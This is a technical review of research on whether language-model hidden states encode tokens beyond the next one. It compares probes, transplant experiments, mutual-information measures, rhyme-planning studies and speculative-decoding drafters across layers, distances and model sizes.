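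Goel and colleagues also compared the hidden state at the mask with the state that the model later computed from the real token. In the upper layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.45 where the guess was accepted and 0.35 where it was rejected. They leave open whether the relevant information in the mask's states comes from the state at $t$ or whether the model assembles it at the mask from the earlier text. Letting the mask attend only to position $t$ would show how much that position can supply.

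## How accuracy changes with layer depth

Pal and colleagues decoded GPT-J's hidden states at each of its 28 layers and found that the best layer depended on the offset. At offset 1, accuracy peaked at the last layer. At offset 2, decoding with the learned prompt, which also uses the correct token at offset 1, was most accurate at layer 14. They interpreted this as evidence that the middle layers encode information about later tokens.

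The two peaks could be stages of the computation, with GPT-J computing "New York" by the middle layers and narrowing it down to "New" in the upper ones. Other studies don't fit this account. Forecasts of the word after "a" or "an" were best in the late layers, and drafters do better with several layers than we would expect if one layer were best. Much of the disagreement comes from the decoders.

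### How many layers remain after a transplant

An appended token such as "New" can attend to a transplanted state only in the layers above the transplant, so a higher transplant leaves fewer of them:

| Transplant after layer | Layers in which "New" can attend to the transplanted state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 27 | 1 |
| 28 | 0 |

At layer 28, the last layer, accuracy at offset 2 must therefore fall to what is possible from the prompt and the word "New" alone, even if the transplanted state contains "York" in full. Offset 1 has no such limit and is easiest to decode at this layer, because only the unembedding remains. The method would therefore produce some contrast between the two curves in any model.

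Early transplants have the opposite problem, because after layer 1 the state at "in" has had only one attention step to collect information about "Madison Square Garden", and the second run doesn't contain those words. Once the state identifies the building, however, the second run has many layers left to look up its location. A success at layer 14 could mean that GPT-J had already computed "York", or only that the state contained what the remaining layers needed to compute it.

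A simple model shows how these effects can combine. Let $s(l)$ be the share of cases in which the state contains enough information, and $r(l)$ the share in which the remaining layers can use it. If the two are independent, the share of successes is

$$a(l) = s(l)\, r(l).$$

Suppose $s$ rises to 0.8 by layer 12 and stays there, while $r$ is 1 up to layer 16 and then falls linearly to 0 at layer 28. Accuracy is 0.8 from layer 12 to layer 16, 0.4 at layer 22 and 0 at layer 28. The curve peaks in the middle layers even though the state never loses information, and a real loss of information in the upper layers could produce the same curve.

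The rise in accuracy from the early layers to layer 14 is easier to interpret than the later fall. The number of remaining layers decreases with depth, so it can't explain the rise. The hidden state most likely becomes more informative over that range, but Pal and colleagues trained a separate prompt for each layer, and some prompts may have turned out better than others.

### Linear probes in GPT-J

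A linear probe applies one matrix to the hidden state at every layer. The model's later layers don't process the result, so the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on how many layers remain.

Pal and colleagues give each probe's best score over all layers and a breakdown by token type at layer 14. In that breakdown, 57.8% of the test positions have a last token shorter than four characters and 42.2% have a longer one. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives each decoder's overall accuracy at layer 14, in percent:

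| Decoder at offset 2 | Layer 14 (calculated) | Best layer (published) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 24.7 | 29.2 |
| Vocabulary probe | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Fixed prompt | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| Learned prompt | 49.1 | 48.4 |

The published figures put the learned prompt about 0.7 points higher at layer 14 than at its best layer, which is impossible, so the figures are inconsistent by about that much. The hidden-state probe's gap between layer 14 and its best layer is larger, at 4.5 points, so its best layer is evidently a different one. That layer is probably near the top, since Pal and colleagues note that reusing the unembedding helps slightly in the layers closest to the last. The vocabulary probe's gap of two points could be chance, so its accuracy may barely change between layer 14 and its best layer.

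These scores give no sign that the second token becomes harder to read above the middle of the network, but the bigram shortcut may hide a decline. The next token becomes easier to read towards the last layer, so a probe that relies on the shortcut will improve there too, even if the upper layers contain less information about the second token itself.

Linear probes can also miss information in the middle layers if GPT-J encodes it there in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The learned prompt's lead of about 24 points at layer 14 is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with the supplied token helping the prompt.

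### Late peaks before "a" and "an"

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, the probe for the word after the article was most accurate in the late layers of every model. Accuracy peaked at the final layer in the French model and Llama-3.3-70B, and at layer 31 in the Italian model. In Llama-3.3-70B, Kim and Lee probed every second layer from 40 to 80, omitting the lower half because the smaller models had shown the strongest effects in the upper half.

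A transplant could not have detected a forecast that first appears in the final layer. The forecast may well form late in this task, since the model needs it only to choose between "a" and "an". It may form at different layers in other kinds of text.

Kim and Lee's probe may also exaggerate the difference between early and late layers, because it can't stretch the hidden state, and reading an early state might require amplifying some directions and suppressing others. Removing this constraint didn't change the peak accuracy, but Kim and Lee don't claim that probes with and without it agree at every layer. The position of the peak is therefore more reliable than the slope leading up to it.

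In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe used the final-layer state before an article to predict the word after the article, and did so far better than in the random-word control, even though that state has to produce "a" or "an". This result is relevant to Li and colleagues' argument that last-layer states are inherently limited to the next token.

The next-token scores may explain how a linear map can decode a later token. One of Kim and Lee's examples describes a character who appears in a comic "as a member" of the Justice League. After "as", "member" could also be a plausible next token, since "as member of" is possible English. The model may rank "member" just behind "a", and a linear map could recover it by suppressing the articles. One could test this explanation by counting how often the word after the next token already ranks high among the next-token candidates.

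### Different positions, different profiles

The best layer also depends on which position the decoder reads. Ma and Rui trained probes at every layer to predict the rhyme word that ends the second line of a couplet. At the last word of the first line, which determines the rhyme, accuracy peaked in the early layers and then declined. A probe can identify that word from the lowest layers onwards. At the line break, accuracy followed a different pattern across layers, and this pattern varied between the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

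They then replaced one state at a time with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme, at the same layer and position. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word was effective at changing the rhyme in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Replacing the state at the line break became more effective over the same layers and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the completions took on the new rhyme. This estimate is based on five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%.

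A state replaced near the top also has few remaining layers through which to influence later words. This could explain a decline above layer 33 but not the rise before it, so the rhyme information probably reaches the line break around layer 30 in this model.

### Specialisation towards the next token

If the upper layers prepare the state for predicting the next token, they might discard information that doesn't help with that prediction. Mehra and colleagues argue that this happens in Pythia, because the KL divergence between each layer's logit-lens probabilities and the model's final ones becomes small well before the last layer in the larger models. A small model's divergence may stay high through more of its layers because the middle layers represent the prediction in a different format from the last layer, rather than because the prediction forms later. A tuned lens, which corrects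 for such differences in format, would help distinguish these explanations.

Even then, settling on "New" by layer 20 wouldn't require a model to lose "York" there, because the last-layer state is the sum

$$h_t^L = h_t^l + \sum_{j=l+1}^{L} u_t^j,$$

where $u_t^j$ is everything that layer $j$ adds at position $t$. The middle-layer state is still one term of this sum. Information in it disappears only if later layers cancel it, though it can become hard to extract when their contributions are much larger.

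Mehra and colleagues tested whether earlier layers would help by giving each head a weighted sum of all the layers below it:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \alpha_l h_t^l, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(w / 0.1)$$

Training adjusts $w$, which has one number per layer. The table gives top-5 accuracy at offset 2, in percent, for models trained jointly with their heads. In both versions, the heads' learning rate was four times the model's.

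| Model | Heads read the layer just below | Heads read a weighted sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 56.2 | 59.0 | +2.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 61.8 | 62.3 | +0.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 62.9 | 64.2 | +1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66.7 | 65.9 | −0.8 |

With 1,000 test tokens per model, only the 410M model's gain is large enough to suggest a real effect. The pattern is also the reverse of what early specialisation predicts. The larger models' next-token predictions settle earliest, so these models should gain most from access to the layers before that point, but the largest model gained nothing.

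The training settings may explain the result at 2.8B. The optimiser, AdamW, changes a number by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. At the listed rate for this model, quadrupled for the heads and falling to zero over about 3,100 steps, each number in $w$ could change by only about 0.04. Dividing by 0.1 makes that 0.4, so no layer could end up with much more than twice the weight of another, and the heads would have received close to a plain average of all layers. At 410M, where the rate is 25 times higher, training could have concentrated the weight on a few layers. This explanation fails if the low rate is a misprint, which it may be.

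Joint training also complicates the comparison, because it can train the upper layers to keep information they would otherwise lose. A weighted sum over the layers of a frozen backbone would have been a better test of specialisation in ordinary models, but Mehra and colleagues don't report one.

Changing the training objective can make later tokens easier to decode from the last layer. *LightMTP* pretrained 24-layer models of about 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token and, from the same last-layer state, the model's own layer-16 states at up to four later positions. Linear probes predicted later tokens better from the last layers of these models than from those of ordinary models. One version also predicted the next token as well as an ordinary model did, as measured by perplexity on held-out web text (1.683 per byte for both).

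A last-layer state can therefore make later tokens easier to decode while still predicting the next token almost as well. Adding a training term that makes the layer-16 states at different positions less alike further improved the predictions of later tokens but raised perplexity to 1.689. The probes read only the last layer, so these results don't show whether an ordinary model's middle layers contain more information about later tokens than its last layer does.

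### Why EAGLE-3 reads several layers

EAGLE-3's drafter receives hidden states from a low, a middle and a high layer at every position. *Speculative Probing* (2026) lists these as layers 2, 16 and 29 for one model, MiniCPM4.1. Adding the lower layers gave EAGLE-3 a much clearer gain than Mehra and colleagues got from their weighted sum.

The difference may come partly from how the two methods combine layers. A weighted sum multiplies all of a layer's numbers by the same weight and adds the layers together, so the head can't take one direction from layer 2 and another from layer 16, but EAGLE-3's trained compression matrix can. Li and colleagues also measured a different task, in which the drafter receives the newest token and drafts several more.

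A hidden state at layer 2 probably represents little more than the current word and its surroundings. The drafter attends to these states throughout the text, which could help it copy a name or continue a repeated phrase, so the gain doesn't show that layer 2 contains a forecast of the second token.

*Speculative Probing* contrasts EAGLE-3 with draft modules that receive only last-layer states and train with the model from the start. Joint training can shape the last layer to suit such a module, much as LightMTP's extra objective does. EAGLE-3 has to work with a frozen model, so it makes sense for it to read the lower layers directly.

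### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A probe of the same design at every layer, trained on ample data, would avoid the transplant's shrinking number of layers. To remove the advantage that the bigram shortcut gives to late layers, each probe could also receive the next token:

$$\hat{p}_{t+2} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\left(A_l h_t^l + B_l\, e(x_{t+1})\right)\right)$$

Here $e(x_{t+1})$ is the embedding of "New", and $A_l$ and $B_l$ are learned matrices. Every layer's probe could then learn that "York" often follows "New", so encoding "New" more clearly in a late layer would do little to improve its probe's accuracy. A probe without $h_t^l$ would provide the baseline.

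One pass of GPT-J over a text produces the states for all 28 layers, so every probe could use the same ten million positions. Storing those states at two bytes per number would take about 2.3 terabytes, but training the probes while the model runs would avoid this. Comparing results from five million and ten million positions would show which layers' scores were still limited by the amount of data.

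The transplant experiment could also compare layers more fairly. Pal and colleagues always wrote a state back into the layer it came from, so the source layer and the number of remaining layers changed together. One could instead write states from layers 5 to 28 into layer 5 of the second run, using a trained matrix for each source layer to convert its states to layer 5's format. Every state would then pass through 23 more layers.

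Together, the two tests would distinguish three things that might happen to the information above the middle layers:

| In the upper layers, information about the second token | Linear probe at each layer | States moved into layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| disappears | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| stays easy to read | accuracy stays level | accuracy stays level |
| stays, but in a form that a linear map can't read | accuracy falls | accuracy can stay level |

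As with flexible probes, the 23 layers after the transplant could still compute "York", so the absolute scores would not show how much GPT-J had already computed. But those layers would be the same for every source, so a drop in score from layer 14 to layer 28 would have to come from the states or from the matrices that convert them.

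## How accuracy falls with distance

Later tokens are usually harder to predict, whichever layer a decoder reads. The accuracy of Pal and colleagues' hidden-state probe fell from 29.2% at offset 2 to 15.8% at offset 4. Others have since trained probes at offsets up to 20. Even a perfect decoder would lose accuracy with distance, because text can continue in many ways.

### The limit set by branching

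Imagine a reader that has the whole text up to position $t$, knows the true probability of every continuation and has unlimited time to compute. Its best guess for offset $k$ is the single most probable token there, so its average accuracy is

$$C_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_x\, p(x_{t+k} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\right].$$

No marginal decoder can do better than this on average. (For top-5 accuracy, the limit is the sum of the five largest probabilities.)

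In the original city example, receiving "New" or "Los" raises a reader's accuracy on the next word from 54% to 94%. A reader with one more token can always predict at least as well as a reader without it, because it could ignore the extra token. Averaged over a long text, $C_k$ therefore can't rise with distance.

At particular positions, accuracy can be higher for a more distant token than for a nearer one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* includes a puzzle in which a model has to write a path through a network from node 1 to node 2. Two paths are correct, so the middle nodes are uncertain, but every correct answer ends in "2".

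Branching makes a whole continuation much harder to predict than a single later token. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.6 at each of eight steps, the sequence of those eight tokens has a probability of $0.6^8$, or 1.7%. But many different sequences have the same token in eighth place, and the probability of that token is the sum of their probabilities. This raises the probability of common tokens most, and $C_k$ never falls below the unigram baseline, which requires no context.

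For example, suppose the best possible accuracy is 60% at offset 1, the unigram baseline is 5%, and each further step halves the lead over the baseline:

$$C_k = 0.05 + 0.55 \times 0.5^{\,k-1}$$

The best possible accuracy is then 18.8% at offset 3, 8.4% at offset 5 and 5.4% at offset 8. At offset 8, even a perfect probe would be within half a point of the baseline, so a probe that only matched the baseline would be close to the best possible accuracy. Accuracy on real text probably levels off more slowly, because a topic or a name can persist for pages.

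Nobody knows $C_k$ for real text, but it can be estimated with a language model. Marginalisation would be too slow beyond offset 2. A faster way would be to sample 2,000 continuations of each text from the model and count the tokens at each offset. Half of the continuations would be used to pick the most frequent token and the other half to estimate its probability, since using the same half for both would make the estimate too high.

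### An open future, a missing fact or a weak probe

Let $S_k$ be the best accuracy that any decoder could reach from the hidden state $h_t$ alone, and $P_k$ the accuracy of the probe that a researcher actually trained. The probe's error rate then splits into three parts:

$$1 - P_k = \underbrace{(1 - C_k)}_{\text{the future is open}} + \underbrace{(C_k - S_k)}_{\text{the state lacks information}} + \underbrace{(S_k - P_k)}_{\text{the probe misses it}}$$

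A published accuracy gives only the total, but researchers can remove the part due to the open future by testing on text the model generated by always choosing its most probable token. $C_k$ is then 100% at any distance, although computing the token may still require running the model $k$ times.

A hidden state can lack information that the text contains. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief state as one that predicts the whole future as well as the full text does. For such a state, $S_k$ equals $C_k$ at every offset. The paper points out that ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee belief states. In a recipe that lists nutmeg among the ingredients, the states halfway through the instructions don't have to contain "nutmeg", because the model can attend to the list when it reaches the step that uses it.

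### Probes on continuations of Pile text

Ma and Rui had each model continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, then used 1,000 of the resulting sequences to train the probes and 200 to test them. The models always chose the most probable token, so each passage had only one possible continuation from a given model. Top-5 accuracy still fell steadily with distance until it reached the unigram baseline at $k = 8$. Uncertainty about which continuation the model would choose can't explain this decline, so either the hidden states lacked information about the later tokens or the probes failed to extract it.

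The test set seems large enough. Its 21,000 or so tokens give a margin of error of about half a percentage point if they are independent. But about 105 tokens come from each sequence, and a correlation of just 0.02 between successes within a sequence would increase the margin to about 0.9 points.

The size of the training set is a bigger concern. If the training sequences were as long as the test sequences, they supplied about 105,000 positions. Pal and colleagues used about as many, but with much smaller vocabularies. Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there is less than one training position per token. For Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the paper, one probe has about a billion weights, or about 10,000 per training position, compared with about 31 for the probes in *LightMTP*.

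A weak signal could therefore have gone unnoticed. Ma and Rui trained each probe for ten passes over the data, and a probe with so many weights can fit accidents of its training examples. The resulting errors on new text could cancel out a small real gain, leaving the score at the baseline. A strong signal would probably have shown up, since the same kind of probe needed only 1,000 training couplets to read rhyme words about eight tokens early. (Rhyme words are also a much narrower set of answers.)

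One way to reduce this risk is to build the baseline into the probe:

$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log f + W h_t^l)$$

Here $f$ contains the frequency of each token in the training text. Because $W$ starts at zero, the untrained probe equals the unigram baseline, and in training the probe only has to learn how the hidden state changes the odds. Stopping training when accuracy on separate text no longer improves would keep the probe from falling far below the baseline.

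Top-5 accuracy can also miss information that a probe has extracted. Suppose a hidden state indicates that the text is about cooking, and the probe raises the probability of "oven" at offset 8 twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%. The five most probable tokens would still be commas, full stops and words like "the", so the probe's top-5 accuracy would be the same as the baseline's.

Averaging over all positions can also hide gains that occur at only a few of them. If the state improved accuracy by 25 percentage points at only one position in 50, the average would rise by half a point, which is within the margin of error. Ma and Rui used this test as a control for their work on couplets, to check that hidden states don't generally carry information about distant tokens. The result supports this for typical positions, but it can't rule out that hidden states occasionally carry such information.

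### Twenty offsets on web text and short stories

*LightMTP* uses far more data for its probes at offsets 1 to 20, including up to 400,000 test positions per offset. With 400,000 positions, the margin of error at an accuracy of around 10% is about 0.1 percentage points. The test text comes from held-out pages of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and the paper's ordinary model has 1.38 billion parameters.

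The paper plots top-1 accuracy without listing the values, and it discusses the ordinary model mainly by comparison with models trained to predict several tokens. From offset 2 onwards, probes generally did better on those models. All the probes were tested on the same positions in the same text, so $C_k$ is the same for every model. The ordinary model's probes must therefore have scored below $C_k$, which means uncertainty about the upcoming text doesn't account for all of their errors.

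One comparison also suggests that the ordinary model's states have some predictive value at longer distances. At offset 12 and beyond, probes on the ordinary model scored higher than probes on a model trained with a separate linear head for each later token. If the ordinary model's probes had only matched the unigram baseline at those offsets, the other model's probes would have done worse than a constant guess. That is possible if they were poorly fitted, and the paper reports no unigram baseline to check against.

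A small lead over the baseline at offset 12 would be consistent with Ma and Rui's result at offset 8. A lead of a few tenths of a point would be detectable in a test with 400,000 positions but not in one with 21,000.

Teoh and colleagues also trained probes for offsets 1 to 20. Their ordinary model is a small GPT-style transformer with 57 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a set of 2.7 million simple stories written by language models. The vocabulary has only 1,000 tokens, so each probe has 768,000 weights. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 256 sequences, each 256 tokens long. That is about 1.3 billion positions, including repeats, so a shortage of data is very unlikely to have limited the probes' accuracy.

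They measured cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a probe gives to the actual token, so lower is better. This would register a change like the one for "oven". However, their plots show only the difference from the ordinary model:

$$\Delta_k = \mathcal{L}_k^{\text{other model}} - \mathcal{L}_k^{\text{ordinary model}}$$

The ordinary model's curve is therefore flat at zero, and the plots don't show how quickly its predictions get worse with distance.

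Teoh and colleagues trained a model to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token, and compared it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same stories. Linear probes on the new model's last-layer states matched the ordinary model's probes at offset 1 and had lower losses at larger offsets, up to 20. The text therefore contains information about later tokens that the ordinary model's last-layer states either lack or encode in a form that a linear probe can't use.

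### An artificial grammar and mutual information

In natural text, nobody knows exactly which later tokens depend on which earlier ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* therefore includes experiments on an artificial grammar. The grammar builds each sentence by expanding a single symbol through several layers. Each step replaces a symbol with a sequence of two or three new ones, picked at random from a few alternatives. The finished sentences have 16 to 67 tokens and follow both local rules and rules that span the whole sentence.

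The paper's two-layer probes clearly beat random sampling only for the next token. They gave no clear signal about this longer structure, even though they took a whole block of hidden states as input. This result is inconclusive because the grammar's random choices may leave little for even a perfect probe to predict at longer distances.

The paper also argues that probe scores are a poor measure of information. A probe's loss depends on how complex its target is, so a change in loss from one target to another need not reflect a change in what the state contains. No calculation on a hidden state can add information to it, yet a probe may score better on the result because the information is in a more convenient form.

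The main experiments instead measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first 8 to 24 tokens of a sentence and collect the hidden states at all these positions, from every layer except the last. In the grammar experiments, this comes to about 135,000 numbers on average.
2. Use a trained network to compress all these numbers into one of 256 codes.
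3. Let the model continue the sentence, and compress the last-layer state at each new position into one of 64 codes.
4. Count how often each pair of codes occurs together, and compute the mutual information from these counts.

If $a$ is the code for the beginning of the sentence and $b$ the code for a later state, the mutual information is

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

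The mutual information between the two codes is zero if they are independent, and it can't exceed 6 bits because the later state has 64 possible codes. The paper divides each value by the largest one in the same experiment, so only the shape of the curve is meaningful.

On the grammar, the mutual information was highest for the state that produces the next token and about a fifth as high for the state that produces the token at offset 11. But in the path puzzle, the early states shared more information with the second node in the middle of the path than with the first. One likely reason is that the second node is easier to find. In the short version of the puzzle, only two nodes connect to the goal, while at least four connect to the start and some of those lead to dead ends. The authors suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

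Retaining a fifth of the original mutual information doesn't mean that a fifth of the tokens are predictable. Some of the remaining information may be unrelated to particular tokens, since both codes could reflect how far the sentence has progressed. Chance also inflates such estimates when there are 16,384 possible pairs, which the paper analyses separately. Most importantly, the first code summarises every position and nearly every layer, so the curve doesn't show what a single hidden state contains.

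### Comparing the curves

The table describes the measurements on ordinary next-token models. The row on units shows why the results can't be compared directly.

| | Ma and Rui | *LightMTP* | Teoh and colleagues | *Internal Planning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | three models, 27 to 70 billion parameters in the couplet tests | 1.38 billion parameters | 57 million parameters | GPT-3 Small design |
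| Text | the models' own continuations of Pile text | FineWeb-Edu | TinyStories | artificial grammar |
| Hidden states | one position, each layer separately | one position, last layer | one position, last layer | all early positions, all layers but the last |
| Decoder | linear probe | linear probe | linear probe | none (compressed codes) |
| Training positions per probe | about 105,000 | up to 1.6 million | about 1.3 billion, with repeats | does not apply |
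| Units (not comparable) | top-5 accuracy | top-1 accuracy | difference in cross-entropy | share of the largest mutual information |
| Baseline | unigram | none reported | the ordinary model itself | none needed for the shape |
| Result for the ordinary model | equals the baseline at offset 8 | generally below models trained on several tokens from offset 2 | zero by definition | about a fifth at offset 11 |

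Twenty tokens cover less text in TinyStories than in FineWeb-Edu. A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens has to split many words into pieces, so "birthday" might take three tokens in TinyStories and only one in Llama-3. Part of the prediction in TinyStories is therefore completing words. Measuring distance in characters instead of tokens would make the offsets more comparable.

Cross-entropy could provide a common scale for the probes. If $H$ is the entropy of the token frequencies and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the probe's loss on new text, then

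$$I(h_t;\, x_{t+k}) \ge H - \mathcal{L}_k.$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the information the hidden state contains about the token at offset $k$. For example, if the entropy is 9 bits and the probe's loss is 8.8 bits, the state contains at least 0.2 bits about that token, even if the probe's top five guesses never change. A loss above 9 bits would give no useful lower bound, but it would show that the probe is badly fitted, which an accuracy equal to the baseline would not show.

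## How accuracy changes with model size

The models in the last comparison range from 57 million to 70 billion parameters, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size. A larger model may be better at working out what comes later in a text, and a single one of its hidden states may also contain a larger share of what the model can work out. The first improvement can look like the second, because a decoder can find more in a better model's hidden state even if that share is unchanged.

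### What the whole model can predict

Mehra and colleagues measured the first effect by marginalisation, which uses the full model and doesn't depend on a trained decoder. They tested Pythia and Llama-3 models of several sizes. Top-5 accuracy at offset 2 rose with model size. It also depended strongly on the task, and was higher for translation than for open-ended text.

Because the method is slow, accuracy on each task was measured on only 200 tokens, the last 20 from each of 10 texts. This gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Differences between sizes within a model family are more reliable than this margin suggests, because models in the same family share a tokeniser and so are tested on identical tokens. The open-ended texts were passages of about 200 tokens written by GPT-4o, and they may be more predictable than human writing.

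Mehra and colleagues attribute the improvement to sharper next-token predictions. On both tasks, larger models needed fewer candidates to cover 99% of the probability for the next token. In one translated passage that the researchers examined closely, larger Pythia models made predictions with lower entropy at most positions.

Sharper predictions improve accuracy only if evidence in the text supports them. Suppose a text has mentioned the Brooklyn Bridge and breaks off before the name of a city. A small model that doesn't use the mention of the bridge gives "New" a probability of 0.6. A larger model that does use it gives "New" 0.95, so the marginalised probability of "York" rises from 0.54 to about 0.86. If the larger model were more confident without using the mention of the bridge, its top guess would still be "York", and it would be right no more often than the small model.

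The results for the fine-tuned Pythia models that served as the baseline for the heads come from a larger sample of 1,000 tokens from 50 translations. The table gives their top-5 accuracies in percent. The last column is the square of the next-token accuracy.

| Model | Next token | Offset 2, by marginalisation | Next-token accuracy squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 82.7 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
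| Pythia 1B | 84.7 | 73.0 | 71.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 86.6 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 88.1 | 77.7 | 77.6 |

The last two columns never differ by more than 1.3 points. This close match may be partly luck, since top-5 accuracies don't have to multiply in this way. But it fits a simple explanation, in which a prediction at offset 2 combines two next-token predictions and a larger model improves both. The gain at offset 2 would then require no special ability to look ahead.

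These results don't show where the model computes its prediction of the second token. Marginalisation runs the whole model again for each candidate, so a larger model could score higher even if its hidden state at position $t$ contained no more information about that token. The heads that Mehra and colleagues trained on frozen models also improved with size, from 50.0% to 60.7%, but nine of those 10.7 percentage points came between the two smallest models.

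### Rhyme words at the line break

Ma and Rui measured what linear probes can decode from single hidden states in more than ten models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". Each model then wrote the second line by always choosing the most probable token. A suitable second line would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

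The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets and kept only the first lines. For each layer and several positions, they trained a vocabulary probe to predict the last word of the second line written by the model being studied. At the line break, this word is about eight tokens away on average, yet the probes there predicted it far more accurately than the offset-8 probes predicted tokens in Pile text.

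To compare models, Ma and Rui subtracted the probe's accuracy at the first token of the second line from its accuracy at the line break, and took the largest difference over all layers:

$$g = \max_l \left(a_l^{\text{break}} - a_l^{\text{first}}\right)$$

The first token of the second line is closer to the rhyme word and can use the same context, so a positive gap suggests that the model does something special at the line break.

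In the Gemma-3 family, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was indistinguishable from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each of these two families, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

The smaller gaps are less certain than their intervals suggest. Each accuracy comes from 200 test couplets, so the difference between two of them has a margin of error of up to ten points if their errors are independent. Picking the layer with the largest difference also favours layers where chance increased the difference, and Ma and Rui's intervals don't account for this selection. Selection could explain much of the 0.11 gap for the smallest Gemma model, but the 0.38 gap is too large for selection to explain much of it.

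A larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean a better forecast. Accuracies of 80% at the line break and 70% one token later give a gap of 0.10, while 50% and 12% give 0.38. The gap measures how concentrated the information is at the line break, so it would be zero if the rhyme word were equally easy to read at both positions.

Larger models also rhyme better, which makes it harder to compare probe accuracy across sizes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had Qwen3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines and checked the rhymes against a pronouncing dictionary. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, while the smaller ones failed. When a model's second line doesn't rhyme, the first line is much less useful for predicting that line's last word, so a probe at the line break has less information to use. Scoring only the couplets that rhyme would make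 the sizes easier to compare.

Ma and Rui themselves offer another explanation. The model may only attend from the line break to the word just before it, so that the hidden state at the line break encodes "fright" and nothing about "night". A probe trained on 1,000 couplets could then itself learn which rhymes usually follow "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, three attention heads at the line break put at least 95% of their attention on the rhyming word, so information about that word does reach the line break. If larger models copy the word there more strongly, the gap would grow with size even if the models predicted nothing about the second line.

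One could test this with many first lines that all end in "fright". The model would end some of the second lines with "night" and others with "light", and a probe that knew only the rhyming word would have to give the same answer every time. A probe that told the two apart would be using something more, though perhaps only the topic of the first line. (Ma and Rui's own follow-up, replacing the state at the line break, had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B.)

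### An article that depends on the next word

A model's choice between "a" and "an" can reveal, without any probe, whether it has taken the following word into account. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". Models of every size produced "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. For "an", the results depended on size:

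| Qwen3 model | Cases requiring "an" |
|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | always wrong |
| 4B and 8B | partly right, improving with size |
| 14B | right in more than 80% |

The smaller models may have been able to find the answer even when they made mistakes. In a related test, models had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" or "are". Those below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They evidently arrived at "1" once they reached its position, but hadn't used it one position earlier to choose the verb.

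Hanna and Ameisen also examined the models' internal features using transcoders. A transcoder is a trained substitute for a layer's feed-forward step that breaks the step's output into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a feature as relevant if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the expected word's score or had that word in at least half of the ten texts that activated it most.

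The smallest models seldom had any such features active. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right, and the 14B model had many in both cases. So within one family, larger models seem to represent more about the token at offset 2 before they produce the token at offset 1. But the transcoders were trained separately for each model, so the counts may partly reflect how finely each transcoder splits the same information. The prompts are also close to dictionary definitions, which makes the answer unusually easy to anticipate.

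### Draft heads on larger models

Draft heads get nearly the same results across models of many sizes. The table gives MT-Bench results for EAGLE at temperature 0, from Zhang and colleagues, and published ones for Medusa-2, from Cai and colleagues. The acceptance rate is for EAGLE's first drafted token, at offset 2, without a tree.

| Full model | Weights in EAGLE's drafter | Acceptance rate at offset 2 | Tokens per pass, EAGLE | Tokens per pass, Medusa-2 |
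|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.24 billion | 79% | 3.94 | 3.47 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.37 billion | 79% | 3.98 | 3.51 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.56 billion | 74% | 3.68 | 3.01 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 0.24 billion | 76% | 3.62 | – |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 0.37 billion | 77% | 3.90 | – |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 0.99 billion | 75% | 3.81 | – |

Vicuna-33B has the lowest score among the Vicuna models with both methods, but its heads were trained on a different kind of text. The two smaller models were trained on ShareGPT conversations, and Cai and colleagues used the same conversations to train the heads for those models. Vicuna-33B was trained on a private dataset, so Cai and colleagues trained its heads on text the model generated. They suspect that this text doesn't match the private data well.

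Zephyr-7B, another chat model with heads trained on self-generated text, produced 3.14 tokens per pass, well below the 3.47 for Vicuna-7B, which is the same size. The training procedure could therefore account for much of the drop at 33 billion parameters. These models were also trained jointly with their heads, so the figures don't describe ordinary hidden states.

Zhang and colleagues kept the full models frozen and trained every drafter on ShareGPT. This may put Vicuna-33B at a disadvantage here too, but probably a small one, because training LLaMA2-Chat-7B's drafter on that model's own answers instead raised its acceptance length only from 3.62 to 3.75. Vicuna-33B's disadvantage disappears at temperature 1, where the model samples its tokens. The three Vicuna models then produce 3.17, 3.20 and 3.22 tokens per pass.

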